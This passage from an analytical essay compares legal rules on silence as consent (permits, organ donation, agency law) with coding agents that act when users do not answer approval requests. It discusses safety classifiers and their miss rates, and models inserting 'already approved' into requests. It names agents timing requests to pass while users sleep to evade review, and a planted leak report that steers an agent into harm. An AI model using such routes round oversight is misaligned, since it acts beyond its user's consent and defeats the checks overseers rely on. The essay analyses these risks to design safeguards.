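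Another part of the decline may come from how NHS Blood and Transplant measures consent. Its consent rate includes conversations with families of people who had opted out, which always end without consent. These made up 256 of England's 2,501 conversations in 2024/25. Without them, that year's consent rate would have been about 65 per cent instead of 58.6. If such conversations were rarer before the law changed, some of the measured decline reflects people using their right to refuse.

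### What families make of silence

The 2024/25 figures from NHS Blood and Transplant show how often families agreed, depending on what the dead person had decided.

| The dead person's position | England | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Had said yes, on the register or otherwise | 86.6% of 1,109 | 88.5% of 52 |
| Had made no decision, so deemed consent applied | 46.3% of 872 | 55.1% of 49 |
| Had made no decision, but deemed consent did not apply | 38.3% of 264 | 60.0% of 10 |

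The Welsh numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. In England, families agree to donation 40 percentage points more often when the person had recorded or spoken a yes than when consent is deemed. Not all of this gap is an effect of the person's decision, because people who register may also come from families that favour donation. Still, when a nurse can point to an actual decision, relatives have a reason to agree beyond the legal presumption. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite American figures consistent with this. Between 2010 and 2012, doctors in New England recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered.

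Deemed consent might have caused the eight-point difference between the second and third English rows, but the third group includes children and people who had long lacked capacity, whose families face a different decision.

The latest figures are worse. In 2025/26, families across the UK refused in 602 of 1,092 cases of deemed consent (55 per cent), and in 167 cases they overruled a relative who had said yes.

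A family's refusal doesn't prove that the dead person would have refused, but the register itself gives a reason to doubt that silence indicates agreement. In January 2026, 40 per cent of people in England had opted in, 4 per cent had opted out and 56 per cent were silent. If 20 per cent of the population opposes donating, then half of the willing people have opted in, but only a fifth of the opponents have opted out. Opponents would make up 16 of the 56 silent percentage points, or 29 per cent, so a silent person would be more likely to be an opponent than a person picked at random. The same holds whenever opponents make up more than about 9 per cent of the population, even if most silent people are willing simply because most of the population is.

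Dutch data suggest that silence can include much opposition. In 2020 and 2021 the Netherlands asked every adult to choose, and recorded those who did not respond as having "no objection". Among potential donors in intensive care whose register entry was checked, the share with no registration fell from 52 per cent in 2019 to 6 per cent in 2025. The share registered as a yes rose by 7 points and the share registered as a no by 19, while "no objection" made up 20 per cent. The figures compare different people in different years, and the pandemic or the new law may have put some people off donating. Even so, the earlier silence can't have meant mostly yes if so many refused when asked. Families of people in the "no objection" group also refused donation more than half the time, although those people had been asked and had not replied.

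### Likely wishes and authority over the body

Supporters of deemed consent argue that opt-in systems lose organs that people would have been glad to give. In the UK, 434 patients died waiting for a transplant in 2025/26, and another 899 left the list because their health had deteriorated. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 85 per cent of Americans approved of organ donation but only 28 per cent had signed a donor card. People can approve of donation without wanting to donate themselves, but an opt-in law probably excludes many who were willing and never filled in the form.

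Any default will get some silent people's wishes wrong. Under an opt-in law, some willing donors are buried with their organs, and under an opt-out law, organs may be taken from people who objected but never opted out. If the wrong is acting against someone's wishes, a legislature can estimate how often each error happens and factor in the lives saved. Deemed consent does well on that test as long as most silent people are willing. Its opponents think the body belongs to the person and others need permission to use it. On this view, a person's likely wish isn't permission, just as it would be wrong to take a friend's car without asking because the friend would probably have lent it.

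Supporters can reply that the dead no longer need their organs, and that opting out is free and requires no reasons. That is a fair answer for people who knew the rule and never got round to opting out, but not for people who had never heard of it, because they did not pass up a chance to object. The Welsh campaign duty and the 12-month residence requirement make such cases rarer. Under English guidance, however, nurses should not conclude that a dead person would have refused just because they did not know about deemed consent.

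The family's practical veto protects such people, but it also lets relatives refuse for reasons of their own. That is easier to justify when the dead person said nothing, because the relatives may know more about the person's wishes than the register shows. Relatives who refuse after the person said yes are usually overruling better evidence of those wishes than they have themselves.

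## What the cases share and whether they carry over to agents

In most of the cases so far, something happened because a person or body did not answer or object. The table compares eleven of them with the timer that Anthropic put into Claude Code in July 2026.

| Case and class of act | Who was silent | Duty to answer | Proof of notice | Period | Effect of silence | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
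| Service licence, Netherlands | Authority | Yes | Acknowledgement of receipt | Eight weeks by default | Licence granted | Authority can revoke it; third parties can object |
| Change to an antenna site, US | City or county | Yes | Application, then a letter after the deadline | 60 days | Request granted | Authority can sue |
| Water quality certification, US | State | Yes | Receipt of the request | At most one year | State loses its veto | Federal agency can still refuse the licence |
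| Medical treatment, German statutory insurance | Insurer | Yes | Patient's application | Three or five weeks | Patient can buy it and claim the cost | A final refusal ends later claims |
| Purchase offer from a stranger | Recipient | No | Makes no difference | Whatever the offeror states | No contract | None needed |
| Confirmation letter, German merchants | Buyer | Yes, if it disagrees | Arrival of the letter | "Without delay" | The letter's terms apply | No effect if the seller misstated the deal on purpose |
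| Subscription renewal, US | Customer | No | Terms shown at sign-up | One billing period | Customer pays again | Cancelling stops later charges |
| Negative instrument, UK | Both Houses of Parliament | No | Formal presentation | 40 days | Law stays in force | Government can revoke it |
| Alliance decision, NATO | Member governments | No | Text sent to each government | Set by the chair | Text approved | One objection before the deadline |
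| Code change, Apache | Project members | No | Message to the mailing list | Usually 72 hours | Change goes in | Author restores the old version |
| Organ donation, Wales | Person who has died | No | Yearly public campaign | Until death | Donation is lawful | Family can object beforehand; none afterwards |
| Clarifying question, Claude Code, July 2026 | User | No | Dialog on a screen | 60 seconds | Agent used its own judgement | Depends on what the agent did |

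In the first four rows, an organisation failed to do something it was required to do, and the law makes it bear the consequences. In most of the other rows, the silent party did nothing wrong but had accepted the procedure beforehand. The subscriber agreed to the renewal terms, NATO's governments agreed to treat silence as consent, and Parliament made its own rule for negative instruments.

Silence doesn't accept a stranger's offer, because the recipient neither owes an answer nor has agreed that silence will count as a yes. Organ donation is the main exception to this pattern. A statute treats silence as consent even though many people never accepted the rule, but in practice hospitals then ask the family. The Claude Code user of July 2026 was in a position much like that of the recipient of a stranger's offer. The user had chosen the program but had not agreed to the timer, and usually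 didn't know about it.

The periods also differ in length. Apache's 72 hours, the shortest fixed period in the other rows, is 4,320 times as long as Claude Code's 60 seconds. In 72 hours, a volunteer can sleep, go to work, and still have time to object.

### The argument for deemed approval

The best case for deemed approval combines five premises:

1. Delay causes harm.
2. The decider had notice of the request and a real chance to answer.
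3. The decider owed the requester an answer.
4. The act meets criteria fixed in advance.
5. The system can correct errors and protect third parties.

If all five conditions hold, letting the requester go ahead at the deadline shifts the burden of delay to the party that caused it, with little risk to anyone else. The American rule on antennas comes close to meeting them, since the county must approve any request that qualifies. The Italian house with one storey too many is a much weaker case, because it breaks the criteria.

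Delay causes harm when a coding agent stops on an early question and the user comes back hours later to find nothing done. But a question doesn't have to stop all the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person running several tasks, each with its own agent, who answers questions only occasionally. While a question is pending, the agent can do the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices. It can also search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if the answer is there. If the agent has two hours of work that doesn't need the answer and the user replies after 90 minutes, the wait doesn't delay the task.

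*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar design for approval requests. The system saves the action with all its details and sends the request to the approver, while the agent carries on with other tasks. If the approver says yes, the system resumes the action where it stopped. A homeowner waiting for a permit can't carry on in the same way, because she can't build the roof until the council has approved the walls. For an agent, the only delay that matters is the time it spends waiting after it has run out of other work.

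Notice is a bigger problem. A council has staff who open its post, while a user is one person who may be asleep. In July 2026 even a user at the keyboard had little warning. According to nocode.tech, the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, and until then the dialog looked as if it would wait. If the user had answered part of a question and stepped away, the timeout submitted the incomplete answer. Software can record that it displayed a question, but that is weaker evidence of notice than proof of delivery to a staffed office.

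### What a principal owes an agent

An authority owes applicants a decision because the state stops them from acting without permission. If no law required permission, the homeowner could build on her own land, so a council that never answers is keeping her from something she might be entitled to do. A coding agent has no comparable claim, because the files, accounts and money belong to the user or the user's employer. A user who ignores its request for a week has not wronged it.

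Deemed approval also makes little sense here as a sanction. Taking away a user's power to refuse because they went to lunch penalises the person the software is supposed to serve and benefits no mistreated applicant.

Supporters of a timer can reply that the user is the one harmed by delay. An agent that continues is sparing the user a wasted evening, as a good assistant would. It isn't enforcing a right against the user, so it doesn't matter whether the user owed it an answer.

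This reply is partly right, since an agent can have good reason to act for its principal without being owed anything. But it changes the argument, because an agent that relies on the user's interests has to show that the user would probably have wanted it to continue, whereas a permit applicant gets deemed approval whether or not the council would have said yes. The user's silence is then only evidence of what the user would have wanted, and it may be poor evidence.

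Whoever would suffer a loss normally decides whether to accept it. A company may prefer to lose a day's work rather than let anyone touch its production database without explicit approval. That might be overcautious, but the company is the one losing the day. If the action could harm the company's customers, saving a day's work is a poor reason to expose them to that risk.

The law on human agents, who act in someone else's interest and at that person's expense, doesn't treat an unanswered message as permission to proceed. Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, translated in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, an agent may depart from instructions if he may assume that the principal would approve. But he must first notify the principal and wait for a decision "unless postponement entails danger".

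For example, a company tells its bookkeeper to pay the electricity bill by bank transfer. The bank's system is down, but she could pay by card for a £20 fee. Under the German rule, she has to tell the company and wait. But if the supplier will cut off the power that evening, she can pay by card without waiting.

Swiss law, in *The Code of Obligations* (1911), lets an agent depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent him from getting permission and he "may safely assume" that the principal would have given it. A manager isn't impossible to reach just because an email has gone unread for an hour. German law, in *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, applies the duty to wait even to someone who steps in without any instructions.

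These rules concern departures from instructions and uninvited help, so they don't fit every question an agent asks. Often the instructions leave a gap. The *Principles of European Contract Law*, a set of model rules that parties can adopt for their contracts, give an agent authority for all acts necessary in the circumstances to achieve the purpose for which it was authorized. An assistant told to write and save a report can therefore choose the file name without asking, because its authority to do so comes from the task.

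Principals do owe answers to some people. The same *Principles* require the parties to a contract to co-operate, so a human agent left without necessary instructions might have a complaint. But a breach of that duty would more naturally entitle the agent to compensation than to wider powers.

A principal can also owe an answer to a third party. If a company's conduct suggests that its buyer is allowed to order 200 laptops, but the supplier has doubts, the supplier can ask the company to confirm. If the company does not promptly object or answer, the *Principles* treat the order as authorised. The company owes the supplier an answer because it gave the supplier reason to trust the buyer.

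The *Principles* give legal effect to a principal's silence towards the agent in one situation. If an agent discloses a conflict of interest and the principal doesn't object within a reasonable time, the principal can't later cancel the contract because of the conflict. The principal's silence doesn't give the agent any authority it lacked.

### Criteria and corrections

Users and companies can set criteria in advance for what an agent may do, and models seem fairly good at following them. In a controlled study in *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted without approval in two of 600 trials where a standing policy required it. They were less accurate in deciding what to ask for. When they had to ask, missing permission lowered their accuracy by 11 to 25 percentage points, and missing information by 12 to 29, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the answers.

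The lower accuracy matters for timers because silence can count as approval only if the question proposes something definite to approve. The study doesn't test how models respond to silence, since the researchers answered each question with an approval, a denial or a modified approval.

It is also hard to justify a timer with fixed criteria. If the criteria clearly allow an action, the agent has standing authorisation and needn't ask. If they don't settle the matter, the agent can't rely on them when nobody replies. De Graaf and Hoogstra raised the same doubt about permits when they asked whether the state still needs to require a licence where deemed approval is harmless.

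A permit office may still have reason to check whether an applicant has described the project honestly, and a user may likewise want to check an agent's reading of the criteria. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, separates a person's approval from the decision to run an action. The approval updates the information in the system, which then tests the action against its policy again. A timeout can also end the wait, but the action must still pass the same test before it runs. Similarly, under the American rule on water quality, the state's silence removes one obstacle, but the federal agency still decides on the licence.

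Someone has to find an agent's mistake before it can be corrected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners often rely on changes, logs and the model's reasoning traces to understand what an agent did. They also want lasting records and a clearer view of what the agent accessed. An agent that guesses wrongly at nine in the evening may build 50 more steps on that guess by morning, so restoring one file may not be enough.

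Third parties are worse off when an agent proceeds on timeout than they are under most permit laws. A neighbour can challenge a building permit, and de Graaf and Hoogstra report a prevailing view that challenges to deemed approvals are very likely to succeed. A customer whose records an agent has moved probably doesn't know that the agent asked a question, and has no comparable procedure for objecting in time.

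### Who sets the timer

A timer that the user sets in advance resembles a standing authorisation because the user knows it exists, chooses its length and can turn it off. But a good standing authorisation also specifies which kinds of action it covers, whereas a five-minute timer applies to any question that comes up, including ones the user never imagined.

The user also needs to know what the agent will do when the time runs out, and accounts of Claude Code still conflict on this. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) warns that Claude Code does not take the option marked as recommended, though a user might expect it to. A user could reasonably accept a rule that takes the selected option but reject one that lets the model choose.

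*Research-Native by Construction* avoids part of this problem by having users declare which named classes of risk they authorise. Changes to that declaration apply immediately, so a user who becomes worried doesn't have to wait for the next turn.

A timer that the vendor sets by default works more like a negative option. The customer has agreed to use the product, and the company treats inaction as acceptance of something further. By the standards of ROSCA, the American law on online subscriptions, Claude Code's original timer failed on disclosure and consent, and an undocumented environment variable was not a simple way to opt out.

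The comparison isn't exact, because a subscription seller gains directly from silence, whereas Anthropic's engineer wanted to stop questions from blocking users' work. Still, a vendor that charges for use may earn more if its agent keeps working. A commenter in the discussion with Thariq predicted that this would become a perverse incentive once companies stop subsidising use. A vendor could address the objection about consent by explaining the timer during installation and asking the user to choose.

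A developer who builds Claude Code into another program could also set a timer, though less visibly. Anthropic has changed Claude Code so that, in such sessions, it denies a permission answer from the host program if the answer sets an undocumented timer field.

A timer set by the model is the closest case to Felthouse. An agent that writes "I'll delete the old branch in five minutes unless you object" is acting like the uncle, who wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. In both cases, the requester invents a duty to reply and chooses the penalty for ignoring it. Unlike the uncle, the agent isn't seeking something for itself, but that doesn't give it the authority to proceed.

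If the agent already had permission to delete the branch, the message is useful because it gives the user a chance to object, which the agent wasn't required to offer. If the agent had no permission, sending the message doesn't give it permission. The user could also have told the agent to announce its plans this way, in which case its authority comes from that instruction.

The harness has to enforce this distinction, since a model can write almost anything into a request. Joshi describes models that add "already approved" to the description of an action. Under Joshi's rule, when a user chooses "always allow", the harness shows what the permission covers and saves it in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. An agent that could write to this file could give itself a standing authorisation.

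### How much silence changes the odds

An agent might use silence as evidence of what the user would say, no matter who sets the timer. A numerical example with invented inputs shows how much the strength of that evidence depends on whether users see the requests.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which users would refuse 100 and approve 900. Users who see a request they would refuse reply 95 per cent of the time. Users who see one they would approve reply only 50 per cent of the time, because they are content to let the timer run out.

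If users see 60 per cent of requests, they see 60 of the 100 they would refuse and reply to 57. They don't answer the other 43, 40 of which they never saw. They also see 540 of the requests they would approve and reply to 270, which leaves 630 unanswered. Users would therefore have refused 43 of the 673 unanswered requests, or 6.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all requests.

If users see only 5 per cent of requests, the chance that a silent user would have refused is 9.8 per cent, so the agent has learned almost nothing by asking. A rate that low may be realistic for a one-minute timer during an overnight job.

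Let q be the chance that the user would have refused, G the gain from an action the user wanted, and L the loss from one the user didn't want, with not acting counted as zero. Acting has a positive expected value if (1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently if L/G < (1 − q)/q.

| Share of requests users see | Chance of refusal after silence | Ratio of loss to gain at which acting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
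| 100% | 1.1% | 90 |
| 60% | 6.4% | 14.7 |
| 5% | 9.8% | 9.2 |
| 0% | 10% | 9 |

If the action saves an hour when the user wants it, the agent should act at the 60 per cent level only if repairing a mistake would take less than 14.7 hours. At the 5 per cent level the limit is 9.2 hours, only about 13 minutes more than the limit would be if the agent had never asked.

These limits assume that the alternative is never to act. If the user will return and answer, acting now saves only the wait. If the wait is ten minutes, acting at the 60 per cent level stops being worthwhile when a mistake would take more than about two and a half hours to repair.

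The assumption that contented users often stay silent matters a great deal. It is plausible if they know the agent will continue anyway. If they think it will wait, those who approve have good reason to click yes, while those with doubts may stop to think. Reversing the two reply rates, with users still seeing 60 per cent of requests, raises the chance of refusal after silence to 15.3 per cent. Acting then stops being worthwhile at a ratio of 5.5, so silence becomes a reason for caution.

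An agent also has to estimate how often users would refuse, and past approvals may mislead it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the true refusal rate is 20 per cent instead of 10, the original reply rates give a 13.3 per cent chance of refusal at the 60 per cent level, and the limiting ratio falls from 14.7 to 6.5.

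Asking again may be better than relying on such estimates. *Research-Native by Construction* accepts only an exact match as an answer, because misreading an ambiguous reply to an irreversible question does more harm than repeating the question. In the example, a phone notification that raised the share of requests users see from 5 to 60 per cent would also raise the number of replies to the 100 requests they would refuse, from about five to 57. Each request would take a user two seconds to settle.

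## Which agent actions could proceed without an answer

An agent learns little about what its user wants from an unanswered question, but it can often carry on without the answer. Suppose a developer at an online furniture shop tells a coding agent at 10 p.m. to move the shop's order records to a new database design and test the result by morning, then goes to bed. By 4 a.m. the agent has sent her six requests, which she doesn't see until 8 a.m.

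### Six requests in one night

The agent asks which file format to use for a report comparing the old records with the new ones. It needs to know how the shop counts cancelled orders, and asks whether it may write the documentation while it waits for an answer. It asks to change the test database. When the disk is nearly full, it asks to delete twelve old backups. It finds that 4,000 customers have incomplete addresses and asks to email them. Finally, it finds the password for the payment system in a public code repository and asks to disable that password.

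| Request | Prior authority | Way to undo it | Effect on others | Cost of waiting until eight | Smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a file format | Implied by the task | Convert the file | None | The report is late | Save both formats |
| Continue unrelated work | The task itself | Version control | None | Most of the night | None needed |
| Change the test database | Probably implied by the task | Restore a snapshot | Colleagues may use the same data | The tests don't run | Change a copy |
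| Delete old backups | None | None | Anyone who later needs the data | The job may stop | Store new files elsewhere |
| Email customers | None | None | 4,000 people | Very small | Write a draft |
| Disable a leaked password | None, unless the company has a rule | Issue a new password | The checkout may stop working | Possible theft | Alert whoever is on call |

The agent could have chosen the file format without asking. The developer can convert the report in a minute, so the agent should pick a common format and note the choice. The agent also doesn't need permission to write the documentation, as long as it doesn't depend on how the shop counts cancelled orders.

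The developer asked for tests, which usually change test data, but her colleagues may be using the same database. A snapshot makes the change reversible only if it can be restored, which the agent can check by restoring it to a separate database. The agent can then run the tests there without changing the original, so it no longer needs an answer.

The task doesn't authorise the agent to delete backups. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case in which an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Even an instruction to keep the disk tidy wouldn't clearly cover backups. Deleting them would also remove the means of correcting other mistakes, including any the agent makes later that night. If the disk fills up, the developer loses some hours of work, but she can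 run the job again.

The emails can wait until morning. The agent can draft the message and list the recipients, leaving the developer a few minutes' work. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that adjusts the risk level of each action. It adds one level if the action affects more than ten records, another for a batch of more than five, and another if the action can't be undone. By this rule, even an email tool rated "low" would reach "critical" for a message to 4,000 customers. But the rule also subtracts a level for an action on a single record, even though disabling one password could stop the shop from taking payments.

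The leaked password is the hardest case because waiting may do more harm than acting. A thief could use it before eight, but if the checkout still depends on it, disabling it could lose the shop a night's orders. The agent should first try to reach someone else, such as whoever is on call. If the company has told the agent to disable any exposed password at once, the agent has a standing authorisation and doesn't need an answer.

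If there is no such rule and nobody can be reached, the best argument for acting is that there is an emergency, as in agency of necessity. But an agent can be wrong about an emergency, and an attacker could plant a convincing report of a leak to make the agent lock the shop out of its own payment system. A company that wants an agent to handle leaks at night should therefore say so beforehand and specify which passwords the agent may disable.

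### Defaults, holding and independent work

One general policy is to continue on sensible defaults. A job that stops on a trivial question at half past ten wastes the whole night, a problem Anthropic tried to solve with its sixty-second timer. If the agent continues on defaults, the developer wakes up to a draft she can correct. In *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, Vaughan similarly suggests instructing automated runs to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision with a comment.

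Supporters of defaults have a good answer to the objection about backups, since the sensible default is to keep them. But the policy relies on the agent to recognise which option is conservative, and in the case of the leaked password, neither option is clearly conservative.

A second policy is to hold or cancel the action if nobody answers. In tests of *Faramesh*, the system refused or deferred the action in all 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops. This shows that the design can work, but the system's maker ran the test on a prototype on a single computer. Pan and Hou's system also holds a risky action until someone approves it. Claude Code ends the whole process if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and there is no way to ask a person.

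An agent that waits for an answer is predictable, and the developer never wakes up to find her backups gone. But a trivial question can still stop its work overnight, and the leaked password keeps working until someone responds.

The third policy is to continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a multi-agent system in which a request that times out goes to a supervisor, which is another AI agent, while agents with independent tasks carry on. The supervisor might know that the shop always uses spreadsheets and settle the file format, but it has no more authority to delete the backups than the agent that asked.

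The companies' guidance for their models combines these policies. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that waiting for people can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It advises Claude to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It also advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This guidance works well for the overnight job but helps less with the password, where both acting and waiting could be destructive.

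The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on agreement beforehand. The user and the assistant settle which side effects are acceptable, when the assistant should pause for approval, and when it must stop unless the user renews its authority. The agreement includes a time limit, but the agent loses its authority when the time runs out, whereas the product timers let it proceed. Similarly, OpenAI's Codex documentation describes a setting for automated runs in which the agent never asks for approval but can only read files.

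### Questions that don't stop the work

Test versions of Codex from September 2026 include two tools for asking the user questions, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (Vaughan, 2026). One suspends the agent's turn until the user replies. With the other, the model immediately receives confirmation that Codex has accepted the question and continues working. Codex delivers the user's reply in a later turn.

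In Vaughan's example, a developer asks an agent to change the login code and write new documentation. The agent asks whether the documentation is for internal or public readers, and starts on the code while it waits. The developer replies "internal", and the agent writes the documentation accordingly. Vaughan recommends using the tool that suspends work when a decision holds up the entire next step or a destructive operation needs confirmation.

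A later test version of Codex collapses waiting questions into a small indicator that shows how many there are. The user can open a question, return to it later or skip it. If the user skips it, the agent receives no reply. Codex sends an answer only when the user submits it, and it blocks submission until the window is large enough to show all the options, so an answer is better evidence that the user saw the choices. The agent still can't tell a skipped question from an unseen one, as in Cursor, but receiving nothing is less likely to mislead it than a message that reads like a decision to skip.

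Each new question also shows a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. Vaughan doesn't explain what happens when the countdown reaches zero, so it is unclear whether Codex has removed the deadline.

Some sessions cannot display such a question, so an agent that asks one there could carry on as if someone might still answer. OpenAI has therefore changed its instructions to the GPT-6 Astra model, which now asks these questions only when the tool is available in the session, according to NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.153.4*.

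Deciding which work is independent of the unanswered question is harder. If the agent leaves cancelled orders out of the new sales totals while it waits to hear how to count them, it has acted on a guess. Any further work on those totals makes the guess harder to correct.

### When an agent should interrupt

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, analyses the policy of continuing only with independent work. In its mathematical model, the person overseeing the agents is available with probability a in each period and can then answer one question. The aim is to minimise delay, searches of existing records, interruptions and use of the person's time, taken together.

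An agent becomes less confident in its search each time it fails. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 30 per cent for the first search to about 4 per cent for the fifth. An agent that has already asked and has no other work should search again while the person is away if q(k)(η + w/a) exceeds the cost of a search, where η is the cost of the person's time spent answering and w is the cost of each period of delay. The person takes 1/a periods on average to become available, so w/a is the expected cost of waiting.

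In one of the paper's examples, w and η are 1, the search cost is 0.1 and the person is available half the time, so the agent should stop after five failed searches. If the person were available in only one period in 50, which is plausible at night, the same formula gives nine.

Having other work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. It can ask immediately and do that work while it waits, whereas searching for the answer first would delay the work. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has a single unit of independent work, even though the agent follows the optimal policy. Asking few questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses its user's attention well.

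An agent also cannot decide alone how urgent its question is, because answering one question delays the others. The paper proposes a policy that estimates these delays by considering tasks in pairs, a case that a computer can solve exactly. Across 864 synthetic cases, the policy's cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than that of always asking the most urgent question, and 29 per cent lower than that of searching once and then asking.

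The researchers also tested the policy with real language models, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the maximum delivery time, while a script played the person. The policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with other policies in one. When the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, its average cost was 11 per cent lower than that of a policy that ignored competition for attention. But that figure is an average over only ten groups of tasks, and the difference varied widely between them.

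In this model, agents never act on a guess, and every answer and successful search is correct, so the model can't show whether waiting is better than continuing on sensible defaults, which is the main dispute about timers. The person's availability in each period is also independent of their availability in the last, although someone asleep at two will probably still be asleep ten minutes later.

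### Letting another system review the action

In automated review, another AI system examines a risky action before the agent carries it out and decides whether it can proceed. The user may be absent, but that absence doesn't count as a yes.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because version control can reverse the edits. A separate model, the classifier, checks other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it by claiming that the user has already approved. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

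Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. An automated reviewer can thus treat weak evidence of consent as permission, just as a timer can.

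Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for the company's coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

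This is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous commands under these conditions, but the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and an AI model graded the harm, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

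OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may act freely. Auto-review examined the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted the user. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

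The figures show how few questions might reach a person, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it and that it never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Both companies are assessing products they sell. Anthropic also commissioned outside tests, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial dangerous actions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Outside testing is better than relying only on internal tests, but Anthropic still chose what to commission and publish. An independent repeat of the tester study, with developers working on their own projects, would be more convincing.

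On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. This change also took effect if the user did nothing, but Anthropic had announced it a week earlier, planned a notice inside the product and explained how to switch back. Users had no such warning of the July timer.

An automated reviewer would probably help with the overnight job. It could block the agent from deleting the backups and let it change a copy of the test database. But it can't determine how the shop counts cancelled orders, or whether the owner would rather lose a night's sales than risk a theft. Someone at the shop has to answer those questions or give instructions in advance.

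### When the explicit yes is careless too

The tester study supports an objection to holding every risky action until the user approves it. If people click yes without reading, their approval may be little better than silence as evidence of consent. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

The objection is right that many approvals are poorly judged, but a timer would let more dangerous actions through. Suppose users refuse 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests they see, as the testers did. If the agent waits for answers, they would stop that share of dangerous actions once they had seen every request. If the agent proceeds on timeout and they see only 60 per cent of requests in time, they would stop about 8 per cent.

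Holding an action until the developer answers also prevents it from happening overnight. This may only postpone the harm if she quickly approves everything in the morning, so the agent should send her fewer requests. It can handle the file format, the documentation and the test database itself, and ask her only about the backups, the emails, the password and the cancelled orders, which deserve some thought.

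Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans but 3 per cent of its permission prompts, though this may be partly because plans more often contain something to disagree with. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

### Safeguards for timed requests

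A company may still want some requests, such as a change to a restorable test database, to take effect if nobody objects. It then has to make sure the agent can't gain from people failing to respond. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent optimised to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. A timer could give such an agent an easy way to avoid review, because a request that nobody sees would be approved when the time runs out.

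The agent should have no control over the timer. The user should decide beforehand which actions can proceed without an answer and how long the agent must wait, and the harness should enforce those limits. Otherwise, the agent could ask for approval at three in the morning and proceed five minutes later, while the user is asleep.

The response period should start only when there is proof that the request reached the user, such as a record that she opened it. Codex instead shows a countdown while the question is unopened and removes it when the user opens the question. If anything happens when the countdown reaches zero, it affects the users who are least likely to have seen the question.

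After that, the period should count only hours when she is at work. If the agent asks at half past midnight and the period is two hours, a developer who opens the request at eight has until ten. No timed request can therefore take effect during an overnight job, so a company that wants more work done at night has to rely on standing authorisations and independent tasks.

Each request should propose one specific action. If the agent asks, "May I free some space and prepare the tests?", silence could count as approval for deleting the backups along with a harmless change. Codex lets an agent send several questions together, which is fine if the user can answer each one separately. The request should name the database, the change and how to reverse it.

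The agent must ask again before taking a different action. *Faramesh* enforces this by tying each authorisation to an exact action. In its maker's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse an authorisation for another action succeeded. *Faramesh* also rejected authorisations based on an outdated policy or system state. Without such a check, silence about a change to an empty test database might still authorise that change after a colleague had filled the database with data.

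The agent should also record its assumptions and which results depend on them. For example, it could write "No answer by 10:00; excluded cancelled orders from the monthly totals" so that the developer knows what to check. It should not write "Approved", because the developer never answered. A comment in the code, as Vaughan suggests, may be enough for a small choice, but the developer might never open that file, so the agent should also list its assumptions in its final report.

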